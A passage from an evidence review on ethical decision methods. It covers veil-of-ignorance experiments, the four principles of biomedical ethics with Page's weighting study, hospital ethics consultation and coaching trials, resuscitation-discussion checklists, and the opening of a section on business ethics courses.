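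Greene, Huang and Bazerman reply in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics and, more importantly in their view, that the veil is a useful tool for making real decisions more impartial. The first claim is weak. People choosing the best bet, given equal odds of being anyone affected, will tend to favor the greater good, so the exercise provides little independent evidence that the greater good is what matters. The second claim is more plausible. In the ventilator paper, Huang and colleagues say that experiments can't settle which policy is right, and they offer the veil as a transparent standard for people who already accept it as a test of fairness. They add that the veil would favor different groups in different circumstances.

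Participants didn't always repeat the answer that the calculation favored, either. In the second ventilator study, 83% of the 18-to-30-year-olds who did the exercise wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator when they might be either patient, but only 62% then called this morally acceptable. In the harvesting task, a selfish person who didn't mind risk would have chosen the largest total harvest, because it gave the highest expected bonus, but most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off.

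Changing the odds is another way to test the objection. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticized the self-driving car experiment because a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian gives participants a selfish reason to favor the pedestrians. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, describe a follow-up by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik in which participants had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Even odds remove the selfish reason to prefer either option, yet participants still gave more utilitarian judgments than people who imagined being only the passenger. The design differs from Harsanyi's veil, however, because it gives one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together.

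The best evidence against the objection comes from a laboratory experiment in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025). It paired people and let one of each pair gain an amount G by making the other lose an amount L. For some decisions, participants knew they had the deciding role. For others, made behind the veil, they knew only that they were equally likely to have either role, and said what they would do if they turned out to be the one deciding. A selfish person should take the money in both situations, because doing so behind the veil still raises their expected payoff by G/2, and their partner's choice determines what they lose if they end up in the other role. Participants nevertheless took the money less often behind the veil. The researchers' explanation is that mentioning the other role prompts people to ask how they would fare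 if everyone acted the same way.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that several earlier experiments found that the veil changed decisions, while others found mixed effects or none. Bruno and colleagues revealed information about a self-driving car accident in stages, and found that the veil's effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned it. The veil is meant to protect judgment from irrelevant influences, but the order of information may be one that it lets through. Whoever writes the exercise also chooses the odds and decides whether to count lives or years, and could make those choices to suit a verdict they already favor.

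## The four principles of medical ethics

The four principles of medical ethics leave far more to the user's judgment than the veil-of-ignorance exercises, which told participants exactly what to imagine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced the principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021), they still defend them as part of a common morality, a set of widely shared norms that apply to everyone, not only doctors.

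*Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* explains that respect for autonomy requires doctors to disclose information and make sure patients understand it, not just leave them alone. Beneficence includes preventing harm, whereas non-maleficence is only a duty not to inflict it. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and resources.

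### From principles to a verdict

*How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* describes how a clinician identifies the principles that bear on a case, specifies them, balances them and applies the result. Suppose a man with a badly infected foot refuses an amputation that would probably save his life. Autonomy favors accepting his refusal, while beneficence favors operating. Non-maleficence supports either choice, since surgery would disable him and the infection may kill him.

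Specification means adding detail to a principle until it can guide a decision. "Respect autonomy" might become "accept a refusal from an adult who understands what will happen without treatment." The doctor then has to find out whether the man understands. If he does, the rule requires accepting his refusal. If fever has confused him, the rule doesn't apply and the doctor still has to decide what to do.

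Beauchamp and Childress define balancing as "the process of reasoning about which moral norms should prevail" when norms conflict. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take over. She stays if the patient will probably die without her.

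The example is easy because almost everyone ranks a life above a library visit. Harder cases require some view of what is good for people and how good it is, and *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that the framework doesn't supply one. Writing more detailed rules in advance would leave less to balance, but Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability and the Problem of Specification* examines the objection that no set of rules can fully capture what morality requires.

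### Turning preferences into weights

If the principles drive verdicts, people who care more about autonomy might judge cases differently from people who care more about avoiding harm. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) tested this with 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. The students read four medical scenarios, about IVF, a doctor's confidentiality, a patient's wish to end their own life, and a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses. For each, they rated how ethical the action was and said whether they would do the same.

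The students then compared principles in the abstract. Page treated truth-telling and confidentiality as separate from autonomy, which gave her six principles and 15 pairs. For each pair, students chose the more important principle and rated how strongly they preferred it, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (strongest preference).

Page converted the answers into weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Thomas Saaty's method for decisions with several criteria. Her example is a participant she calls Person A. Each number in the table is the importance of the row's principle relative to the column's, so the 7 in the autonomy row has its reciprocal, 1/7, in the beneficence row. The columns follow the same order as the rows.

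| Principle | N | J | A | B | T | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence (N) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | .17 |
| Justice (J) | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | .20 |
| Autonomy (A) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | .27 |
| Beneficence (B) | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | .11 |
| Truth-telling (T) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | .06 |
| Confidentiality (C) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | .19 |

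A rough way to get weights is to divide each row's total by the total of the whole table. Autonomy's row adds up to 14 and the whole table to about 60.8, so autonomy gets .23. But this counts a preference for a principle over truth-telling, which Person A cares little about, as much as a preference for it over justice. The Analytic Hierarchy Process corrects for that by multiplying each comparison by the weight of the principle in that column, adding up the rows again and rescaling the results to total 1. It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

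The final weights w are the principal eigenvector of the matrix. For every principle i, the sum of aᵢⱼ × wⱼ across its row equals λ × wᵢ, where aᵢⱼ is the comparison of i with j and λ is the same for every row. For Person A, λ is about 7.75. For autonomy, the sum is (1 × .17) + (3 × .20) + (1 × .27) + (7 × .11) + (1 × .06) + (1 × .19) = 2.06. Dividing 2.06 by 7.75 gives .27, the weight in the table.

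Person A gave inconsistent answers. They rated justice three times as important as non-maleficence, and autonomy three times as important as justice. Autonomy should then be nine times as important as non-maleficence, but they rated the two equal.

Saaty's consistency ratio measures this problem on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is the average for random answers. With six principles, perfectly consistent answers give a λ of 6. Person A's λ of 7.75 gives (7.75 − 6) ÷ 5 = .35. Dividing that by 1.24, the average for random tables of this size, gives a ratio of about .28. Saaty recommended a maximum of .10, and the average in Page's sample was .32.

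### What the weights predicted

Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, about one and a half times that of the next principles. The other columns give the correlation between each principle's weight and students' ratings of the action in each scenario, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Principle | Mean weight | IVF | Blood transfusion | Confidentiality | End of life |
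|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | .25 | .11 | .11 | .01 | −.02 |
| Justice | .16 | .01 | −.03 | −.07 | .01 |
| Autonomy | .16 | −.04 | −.01 | −.01 | .12 |
| Beneficence | .15 | .01 | .06 | .12 | −.06 |
| Truth-telling | .12 | −.17 | .00 | −.14 | −.05 |
| Confidentiality | .16 | .00 | −.15 | .07 | .00 |

None of the 24 correlations was statistically significant. The largest, −.17, would account for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Autonomy was central to the transfusion and end-of-life cases, but the weight students gave it had almost no relationship with their judgments of the first and a very weak one with their judgments of the second. The result was the same for what students said they would do themselves.

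Page's data are too weak to establish her conclusion that people say they value the principles but don't use them directly when deciding. With 94 participants, each correlation has a margin of error of about .2 either way, so the true figure for autonomy in the end-of-life case could be around .3. Inconsistent answers also add noise to the weights, which tends to push correlations toward zero. Page found that removing the most inconsistent students left the average weights unchanged, but an average can be stable even when the individual weights are inaccurate. The participants were also psychology students, most of whom had probably never had to make such a decision.

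Everyone judged the scenarios before comparing the principles, so students could have adjusted their principles to match their verdicts, as the philosophers in the 2012 trolley experiment seem to have done. That would have produced correlations, but Page found none. Like many of the non-philosophers in that experiment, the students may not have connected the abstract questions with the cases. More importantly, Page never asked them to apply the principles to the scenarios. She tested whether people's general preferences predict their verdicts, not whether working through the principles would change them.

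### Principles without fixed weights

Practitioners also seem to change their priorities from case to case. *Professional and personal hierarchies of ethical principles* (Landau and Osmo, 2003) asked Israeli social workers to rank twelve principles. According to Page's summary, 45% put protection of life first, but the social workers agreed little about the rest and changed the importance they gave to principles depending on the details of each case. *The role of ethical theories in decision making by social workers* (Osmo and Landau, 2006), a later study of 62 social workers, found that they used different kinds of argument to justify a ranking in the abstract than in specific situations.

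Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Perception of and attitude toward ethical issues among Korean occupational physicians*, about 150 doctors chose from the four principles in response to each of eight invented cases. Justice was the most common choice in the first case (64%), autonomy in the second (59%) and beneficence in the fifth (83%). *The voice of the profession*, a study of general practitioners, suggests that one principle can dominate a doctor's view of a case to the exclusion of the others, so some doctors may do little balancing.

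A defender of the framework would say that most of this is how it should work. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics*, a teaching page, tells clinicians to determine which principle carries more weight "in the particular case." A doctor may reasonably put autonomy first when a competent adult refuses surgery and justice first when two patients need the same bed. On this view, clinicians shouldn't have the fixed weights that Page looked for.

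The reply is fair, but it makes the claim that principles guide decisions much harder to test. If the weights can change with every case, a doctor can choose weights that justify almost any verdict, just as the committee could with its scoring matrix for the home medical test. Page suggests that principles might predict judgments better if people rated them in the context of a specific scenario. They might, but the correlation would also be high if people chose their weights to fit their verdicts.

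Evidence would be more convincing if clinicians set their rules before judging cases. They could specify, for example, when to accept a refusal from a feverish patient, and researchers could then check whether those rules predict their verdicts on new patients. Researchers could also vary whether the patient understands the treatment, which should affect how much weight a doctor gives to his refusal. Doctors might still respond to the right facts by intuition alone. To show that the framework made the difference, researchers would need to assign some clinicians at random to use it, as in the hospital trials of ethics consultation.

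### Inferring weights from doctors' choices

Another approach is to ignore what doctors say about principles and work backward from their decisions. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 US physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the physician must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. The benchmark scores each option +1 for every principle it promotes, −1 for every principle it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's scores from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for each principle. The researchers then found the weights that best fitted this equation:

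log-odds of choosing the first option = (w₁ × Δ autonomy) + (w₂ × Δ beneficence) + (w₃ × Δ non-maleficence) + (w₄ × Δ justice)

The weights were detectably unequal for 11 of the 25 physicians, whereas chance alone would produce about one. So some doctors seem to favor certain principles across many cases. Autonomy had about 44% of the total weight for the panel as a whole, whereas Page's students preferred non-maleficence. The design may partly explain this, since every case states what the patient or the patient's representative wants.

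This is better evidence of stable priorities than Page's, but it doesn't show that principles produce the verdicts. A doctor who dislikes confrontation and usually gives patients what they ask for would get a high autonomy weight without thinking about autonomy. The method also estimates one set of weights per doctor, so it can't show whether doctors adjust those weights sensibly to each case.

Eight other physicians independently scored whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral toward each principle, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a principle was involved. Users of the framework can therefore disagree about which principles apply before they start weighing them.

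### When experts get the same case

Chandak and colleagues' physicians frequently disagreed, which suggests that the principles may not firmly guide even people who know them well. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option. Their overall agreement was .244 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases without an obvious answer. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, 12 physicians agreed with one another on 55.9% of comparisons.

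Surveying ethics consultants, who advise hospitals on such cases, is a more demanding test. One such survey, at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, presented seven versions of a case about a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. Most respondents served on ethics committees, and 62% were consultants. They broadly agreed on only one version, in which both the patient's written instructions and the family favored stopping life-prolonging treatment. In that version, 93% recommended stopping all of it.

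Respondents' recommendations in that survey were also related to whether they would want such treatment themselves. This could be because consultants sometimes justify a personal preference in professional terms, but it could also happen without any rationalization. A consultant who sincerely believes that life in this state has no value would refuse treatment for herself and recommend stopping it for others.

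Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, looked more closely at why experts disagree. They gave a case to an American team and a Japanese team, each made up of a physician and an ethicist. The patient was a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer swallow and kept pulling out her feeding tube. Her daughter-in-law opposed further invasive treatment, while her grandson would accept a surgically placed tube to keep her from starving. The American team recommended only comfort care. The Japanese team recommended an intravenous drip while exploring ways for her to eat by mouth.

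The four people's reasons show how a shared framework can lead to different verdicts, though they can't represent two countries and the teams had different laws and medical customs in mind. All four thought the patient could not decide for herself and a representative should express her wishes, not the representative's own. They disagreed about whether she was dying and whether feeding her would do any good. The American physician called a surgical feeding tube "pointless" for someone with such severe dementia, while the Japanese physician thought it socially important to keep her alive as long as her family wanted it. A principle of beneficence would not settle that disagreement, because the two physicians had different ideas of what counts as a benefit.

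## Ethics consultation, coaching and checklists in hospitals

When relatives and doctors disagree about a case like that of the 92-year-old woman and her feeding tube, many hospitals let staff call in an ethics consultant, a team or a committee, depending on the hospital. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 studies of the practice. Researchers have randomly assigned consultations and related kinds of training to hospital cases, so this evidence concerns decisions about real patients.

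### What happens in a consultation

At National Taiwan University Hospital, consultants were encouraged to follow five steps, which Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, set out:

1. Gather the relevant facts.
2. Clarify the concepts that people are using.
3. Clarify the ethical and legal norms that apply.
4. Identify a range of morally acceptable options.
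5. Help the people involved reach a consensus.

In the feeding-tube case, a consultant would ask how far the dementia had advanced and what the woman used to say about such treatment. The family might need to hear what comfort care includes and what it means to speak for her. The consultant would then describe the acceptable options, perhaps comfort care or a drip for a limited time, and try to get the daughter-in-law, the grandson and the doctors to agree on one.

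A doctor could work through the first four steps alone, using the four principles. But she would choose which facts to look up and whose opinions to seek, and nobody would object if her choices favored a decision she had already made. A consultant hears from people who disagree and usually has no earlier treatment decision to defend. The theories of Haidt and of Mercier and Sperber both predict that reasoning is more likely to change minds in this kind of exchange than when someone reasons alone.

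Consultation also lets nurses reopen a question that a doctor considers closed. Nurses made 37 of the 62 consultation requests in the study by Chen and colleagues. Sixteen requests involved disagreement within the medical team, and attending physicians made only three of those.

Hospitals differ in how much power they give the consultant. Bell and colleagues describe models in which the consultant only guides the discussion and others in which the consultant has authority to decide. Consultants' own biases matter more when they have more authority. The survey of ethics consultants described earlier found that their recommendations were related to the treatment they would want for themselves.

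### Trials in intensive care

Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues published a large randomized trial in 2003, covering adult intensive care units (ICUs) in seven US hospitals. Patients qualified only if there was a conflict over values in their treatment. The consultation group had 278 patients, and 273 received usual care, according to *Ethics consultations can help resolve conflicts*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency that supported the research. The consultants covered the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes and quality of life. They then helped carry out any agreement between the parties, or looked for ways to settle the dispute.

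*Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that about as many patients died in the consultation group as in the comparison group. Among those who died, patients in the consultation group spent less time in the hospital and on a ventilator. Outcomes for survivors did not change.

*Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which ethics consultation began earlier, before anyone had recognized a conflict. The team, which included Schneiderman, studied 384 patients who had spent at least five days in the ICU of a San Francisco hospital. They randomly assigned 174 to an ethicist, who followed a nine-step process to look for open or hidden conflicts and address them. This time, consultation made no detectable difference. The table compares these results with Schneiderman's, which are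 taken from Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*.

| Patients who died in the hospital | Schneiderman: consultation | Schneiderman: usual care | Andereck: consultation | Andereck: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 | 23 | 21 |
| Days in the ICU | 6.4 | 7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
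| Days of artificial feeding and fluids | 7.4 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 15.9 |

The simplest explanation is that consultants help when there is a dispute to settle and have little to do when everyone already agrees. The comparison can't establish this, because the hospitals and patients differed in other ways, and only 108 patients died in Andereck's trial, which may be too few to detect a modest effect.

Schneiderman's result is also hard to interpret. Patients were randomly assigned to receive a consultation, but comparing only those who died gives up some of the protection that random assignment provides. The similar death rates make this less worrying. A larger problem is that, for someone who dies in the hospital, a shorter stay means an earlier death. Andereck and colleagues defined life support as nonbeneficial if the patient had been in the ICU for five days and then died before discharge, but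 the staff could not have known at the time who would die. Three fewer days in the hospital may have spared one patient pointless suffering and kept another from seeing a son who was flying home.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure agreement about the goal of care, which is closer to the purpose of consultation. They randomly assigned 33 ICU patients to consultation and 29 to usual care, and reported consensus in 85% of the consultation cases and 24% of the others. But they defined consensus differently in the two groups. A consultation case counted as consensus if someone followed one of the options the consultant had suggested, while under usual care the family and the medical team had to agree. A case in which the family gave in reluctantly could therefore count as consensus in the first group but not in the second.

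The consultation patients also had shorter hospital stays, with a median of 25 days compared with 70 in the usual-care group. After the conflict began, the medians were 7 and 21 days. Most of the 45-day gap therefore seems to have arisen before the conflict, when a consultation could not yet have had any effect, although subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. With only 62 patients, chance may have put more long-stay cases in the usual-care group. The 14-day difference after the conflict is more relevant to whether consultation shortened stays, but it could also partly reflect differences between the groups.

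Pooling more trials hasn't shown a clearer benefit. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 randomized trials of consultations, family meetings and decision aids, involving 3,678 ICU patients. It found no reliable effect on mortality and almost no effect on the quality of decision-making (0.02 standard deviations). ICU stays were shorter only among patients who died, and that difference (0.15 standard deviations) was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The paper lists mortality as the only outcome taken from Andereck's trial, so the average for ICU stays probably leaves out that trial's finding of no difference in ICU days.

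### Mandatory consultation

Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required ethics consultations since 2013 whenever a patient, relative or staff member asks to stop life-sustaining treatment. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, followed 1,150 patients there from 2013 to 2020, of whom 437 had neurological conditions. Among those 437, the average hospital stay fell from 30 days in 2013–2014 to 23 days in 2018–2020, and the average time from consultation to withdrawal of treatment fell from 5.0 days to 2.6.

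Every patient in this single-hospital cohort study had a consultation, so it can't show what would have happened without one. It can show how neurological patients differed from others and how both groups changed over time. But Taiwan amended its law on withdrawing treatment in 2013, and doctors may have become quicker to act as they got used to the new rules.

Under the policy, somebody has to ask to stop treatment before the team arrives, so a consultation can begin with a conclusion already proposed. The team meets the family, asks what the patient would have wanted and explains that stopping treatment is not abandonment. This may greatly comfort a family that was right to ask, but the same explanation could make a hasty request easier to defend. The team's leader, a trauma surgeon with a bioethics degree, sometimes also acted as the second specialist who assessed whether the patient was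 terminally ill, and so had a role in both the medical judgment and the ethical discussion that depended on it.

### Coaching doctors in Ghent

An ethics consultant usually deals with one case at a time. Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024) tried to change how doctors approach such cases in general, as they report in *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*. Their year-long trial, CODE, took place in ten departments of Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. Each department had a four-month coaching period that began at a randomly assigned time (a stepped-wedge design), so the team could compare patients admitted after at least a month of coaching with those admitted earlier.

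The coaching gave doctors training and feedback rather than a list of principles to apply. They attended a two- to three-hour session on ethical decision-making, and a coach watched their team meetings and gave feedback. Psychologists also offered them individual sessions on reflecting on their own reactions, leading a team and handling group tensions. Of the 93 doctors, 50 took up the individual coaching, attending an average of about four sessions each.

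The main outcome for patients was a written order not to put them on a breathing tube or attempt resuscitation. Doctors wrote such orders for 3.4% of patients in the coached group and 1.9% of the others. One-year mortality was similar, at 14.5% in the coached group and 15.1% among the others.

However, Benoit and colleagues had planned a different comparison, limited to patients whom at least two doctors or nurses had flagged as possibly receiving too much treatment. They calculated that they needed 605 such patients, but staff flagged only 125, and 83 remained after the researchers excluded those who already had an order or whose outcome was missing. They then decided to analyze all 6,614 eligible patients. Such a post hoc comparison is weaker evidence because researchers who can try several comparisons have more chances to find a difference by luck. The team limited this risk by analyzing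 few outcomes, but conceded that they could not fully claim the coaching caused the increase.

The result for the 83 flagged patients has a more obvious flaw, because its confidence interval is too narrow for such a small group. The published rates of getting an order, 29.7% with coaching and 19.6% without it, match 11 of 37 patients and 9 of 46. The odds ratio is therefore (11 ÷ 26) ÷ (9 ÷ 37), or about 1.7, and a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 4.8. After adjusting for differences between departments, the researchers reported an odds ratio of 4.24, with an interval of 4.21 to 4.27. That adjustment can change the ratio, but 20 orders are too few to estimate it to within 1%. When the researchers also adjusted for age, sex and illness, the interval ran from 0.54 to 25.5. The narrow interval probably came from a statistical model that did not fit properly,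 and the small group provides almost no evidence about whether coaching worked.

Timing may explain part of the increase among all patients. Each department's coached months came after its uncoached ones, and a hospital-wide campaign about the study ran throughout the year. The published models adjust for department, age, sex and illness, but not for the date, so a general rise in such orders could look like an effect of coaching.

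Doctors and nurses also rated the hospital's ethical climate before and after the study, in a questionnaire that covered topics such as leadership and how openly teams discuss cases. The average score barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.47. Scores for ethical awareness rose, but scores for mutual respect within teams fell. When asked why they had flagged so few patients, 44% of nurses mentioned fear of blaming doctors and 43% doubted that flagging would change anything. Coaching only the doctors may have made nurses more aware of problems that they still felt unable to raise.

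The Ghent team has planned a second trial that includes nurses and other staff. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, listed April 2026 as the start date. The main outcomes are again written orders and ethical climate, but the researchers also plan to ask patients and relatives about their satisfaction, their anxiety and the quality of the patient's death. These additions matter because the first trial collected too little information from patients and families to analyze.

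### A checklist for discussing resuscitation

*A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured method. "Code status" is the record of whether staff should try to revive a patient whose heart stops, and a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order tells them not to. The trial randomly assigned 206 residents, doctors still in training, who cared for 2,663 patients in six Swiss teaching hospitals. It excluded patients who had almost no chance of a good recovery after resuscitation, because the researchers wanted cases where either choice was reasonable.

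Residents in the intervention group attended a one-hour workshop on shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical evidence and the patient values and preferences. They used a five-part checklist to practice on a simulated patient. It covered engaging the patient, giving information, exploring preferences, recording the decision and reviewing any advance directive. They also had a decision aid with pictures of resuscitation and a patient on a ventilator, and a graph of likely outcomes. An instructor then accompanied each resident to at least three real discussions and gave feedback. The other residents attended a one-hour workshop on general communication skills, without the checklist or decision aid.

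| Outcome | Checklist group | Usual-care group | Adjusted risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNR order on record | 50.0% | 37.2% | 1.37 (1.25–1.50) |
| High uncertainty about the decision | 21.3% | 36.7% | 0.65 (0.54–0.78) |

Both ratios compare probabilities, not odds. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and hospital, patients in the checklist group were 1.37 times as likely to have a DNR order recorded on the day of the discussion. The unadjusted difference was 12.8 percentage points, or about one extra order for every eight patients. The second ratio concerns a questionnaire that scores uncertainty from 0 to 100, with 25 or more counting as a relevant level of conflict about the decision. Patients in the checklist group were 0.65 times as likely to score that high. Only the 1,954 patients who were willing and available to be interviewed could be included in this result.

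This study gives much stronger evidence of a changed decision than the Ghent trial because it had many more clusters (206 residents rather than ten departments) and the researchers chose the main comparison in advance.

### Is a changed order a better one?

A DNR order is better for a patient who understands what resuscitation involves and would not want it, and worse for one who would. Counting the orders therefore doesn't show whether decisions improved. Becker and colleagues designed their trial to detect a rise in DNR orders from 30% to 45%, but a fall caused by the checklist could also have been an improvement.

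The best reason to think the decisions improved is that patients learned about resuscitation. Those in the checklist group scored 4.0 out of 6 on a knowledge test, compared with 3.2 in the other group. Fewer than 20% of people whose hearts stop in a hospital survive to go home, and about 40% of survivors have substantial neurological damage. Patients often overestimate their chances, so these facts give them a good reason to reconsider, and a doctor who corrects their mistake is not manipulating them.

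Lower uncertainty is weaker evidence because people can feel surer when they understand their options or when a doctor has nudged them toward one. Patients in the checklist group reported slightly more pressure, though the averages were very low in both groups, at 0.7 and 0.4 on a ten-point scale. The researchers didn't collect detailed data on what the residents said or measure whether patients regretted their choice.

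The information in a decision aid can also be accurate on average but misleading for a particular patient. Among patients who took part in a later follow-up, some had a 27% chance of surviving resuscitation in good neurological condition and others had a 9.4% chance, according to a standard prognostic score. A single graph of average outcomes would understate the first group's chances and overstate the second's. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, an independent appraisal of the trial, adds that the pictures were sanitized and that nobody knows whether more graphic ones would have changed the results.

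That follow-up, *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect* (Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence about whether patients stood by their choices. After an average of 3.2 years, 36.1% of the surviving checklist patients had a DNR order, compared with 29.8% of the other survivors. The published counts of people who switched imply that the original figures for these survivors were about 43% and 27%, so the gap had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to about 6.

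Part of the gap closed because 64 checklist patients had switched from DNR back to full treatment, compared with 33 in the usual-care group. But the checklist group had more DNR orders to reverse. About 22% of its original DNR patients switched back, compared with 19% in usual care, so the checklist doesn't seem to have led to decisions that patients were unusually likely to reverse. Among patients who had originally wanted resuscitation, those in usual care were about twice as likely as those in the checklist group to choose DNR later, which suggests that the checklist partly brought forward decisions that some patients would have made anyway.

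The stability of the orders doesn't necessarily mean that patients were well informed, though. More than a third of the patients had not returned to the hospital, so nobody there had updated their code status. By the follow-up, both groups scored 2.5 on knowledge, and only about a third of the patients interviewed remembered the original discussion. Bissmann and colleagues recommend repeating the conversation, which seems sensible if the order is justified by the patient's understanding of it.

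Comparing death rates can't settle the question either. Thirty-day death rates were similar in the Swiss trial, but fewer than 1% of patients had a cardiac arrest in the hospital, so the orders almost never came into effect. Even in a larger trial, equal mortality would show only that the orders did not increase deaths overall. Death rates don't distinguish a patient who died after a resuscitation she didn't want from one who died without a resuscitation she wanted.

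A more informative trial would ask patients about their values before the discussion. Some would accept a high risk of brain damage for a small chance of survival, while others would consider such damage worse than death. A good checklist should increase DNR orders in the second group but not in the first, unless patients in the first had misunderstood their chances. If orders rose equally in both groups, the checklist would probably be steering patients without improving their decisions, as the veil-of-ignorance exercise may do. Researchers should also check whether staff later gave patients the care they had chosen, which Bissmann and colleagues were unable to do.

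The worry about steering is reasonable because researchers in this field so often define success as less treatment. Schneiderman's team looked for fewer days of life support, and the Ghent and Swiss teams looked for more orders to withhold it. Bell and colleagues note that critical care societies recommend consultation to prevent inappropriate treatment, but that families may not share clinicians' values. Overtreatment is worth studying because it can be painful and futile. Still, a hospital that adopts a tool because it reduces treatment, and then describes this as respect for patients' wishes, may be rationalizing a policy it wanted for other reasons, such as cost.

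A sister trial shows how a checklist can have a decision built into it. *Checklist-Guided Code Status Discussions* (Arpagaus, Arpagaus and colleagues, 2025) studied 177 patients for whom doctors considered resuscitation futile. The checklist had residents explain that the team would not attempt resuscitation and would concentrate on palliative care, instead of offering a choice. DNR orders were somewhat more common with the checklist (89% compared with 82%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer patients wanted intensive care (36% compared with 52%), and residents found the conversations easier. Telling patients that a treatment won't work may be honest and kind, but fewer requests for intensive care can't show that the checklist helped patients apply their own values.

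### Checklist, training or outsider?

Besides the checklist, residents in the successful Swiss trial received teaching about shared decision-making, facts about survival, a graph and other pictures to show patients, practice with a simulated patient, and an instructor at their side. The control group also had a workshop, so an hour of general communication training can't explain the results, but any other part of the package could. Residents may have tried harder because an instructor was watching during 20% to 33% of their discussions. The graph might also have worked as well without the checklist.

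Researchers could test the components separately by assigning residents to the checklist alone, the teaching alone, both or neither, then giving the decision aid to a random half of each group. If the checklist alone worked as well as the full package, hospitals could save money by adopting only the checklist. If it had no effect, hospitals that used it without the teaching would have records suggesting that conversations had improved when they had not.

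The value of an outside person is equally hard to isolate. Schneiderman's consultants were independent and also structured the discussion, and no third group received only one of the two. In Ghent, outsiders coached doctors without giving them a checklist for each case, but the evidence is too weak for a useful comparison. Andereck's trial shows that adding a trained ethicist and a nine-step process doesn't always change what happens to patients.

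One promising method is to organize disagreement deliberately, for instance by appointing a team member to argue against the favored plan. Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in intensive care units*, report that this improves decisions in controlled studies, mostly outside medicine. Hospital programs that encourage staff to speak up usually include other training too, so their results can't show how much the disagreement itself contributes. The closest clinical evidence comes from diagnosis, where doctors were more accurate on cases that invite bias when researchers prompted them to weigh alternatives. Similarly, Koriat found that giving reasons against an answer reduces overconfidence. But a diagnosis can turn out to be right or wrong, and researchers have yet to show the same benefit for decisions about when to stop treatment.

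## Ethics courses and exams in business

The Swiss residents learned their checklist shortly before using it, and an instructor watched some of their conversations with patients. Business schools and companies, by contrast, usually teach ethics long before the decisions they hope to improve. A student who takes an ethics course at 22 may not face pressure to hide a loss until age 35.

### What the courses teach

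Suppose a manager asks an employee to book a sale in December, although the customer won't sign until January. A course on rules would have taught the employee that accounting standards forbid this. A course on moral theory might have her consider whether it harms investors, or whether she could accept every company doing the same. Some courses teach a stepwise model, where she would establish the facts, work out who is affected, list her options and predict the consequences of each. In others, students debate cases like this one, often taken from real scandals. An article from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, describes another approach, which is to explain how an organization's culture can produce misconduct.

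According to *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (Gulseren and Turner, 2019), most ethics programs draw on the work of the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and James Rest. Kohlberg thought moral reasoning develops in stages. Rest divided moral development into four parts: noticing a moral issue, judging what is right, wanting to do it, and having the character to do it consistently. Courses mostly focus on the first two, which are easier to teach. They are based on the assumption that people who recognize an ethical problem will then act well.

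### The average effect

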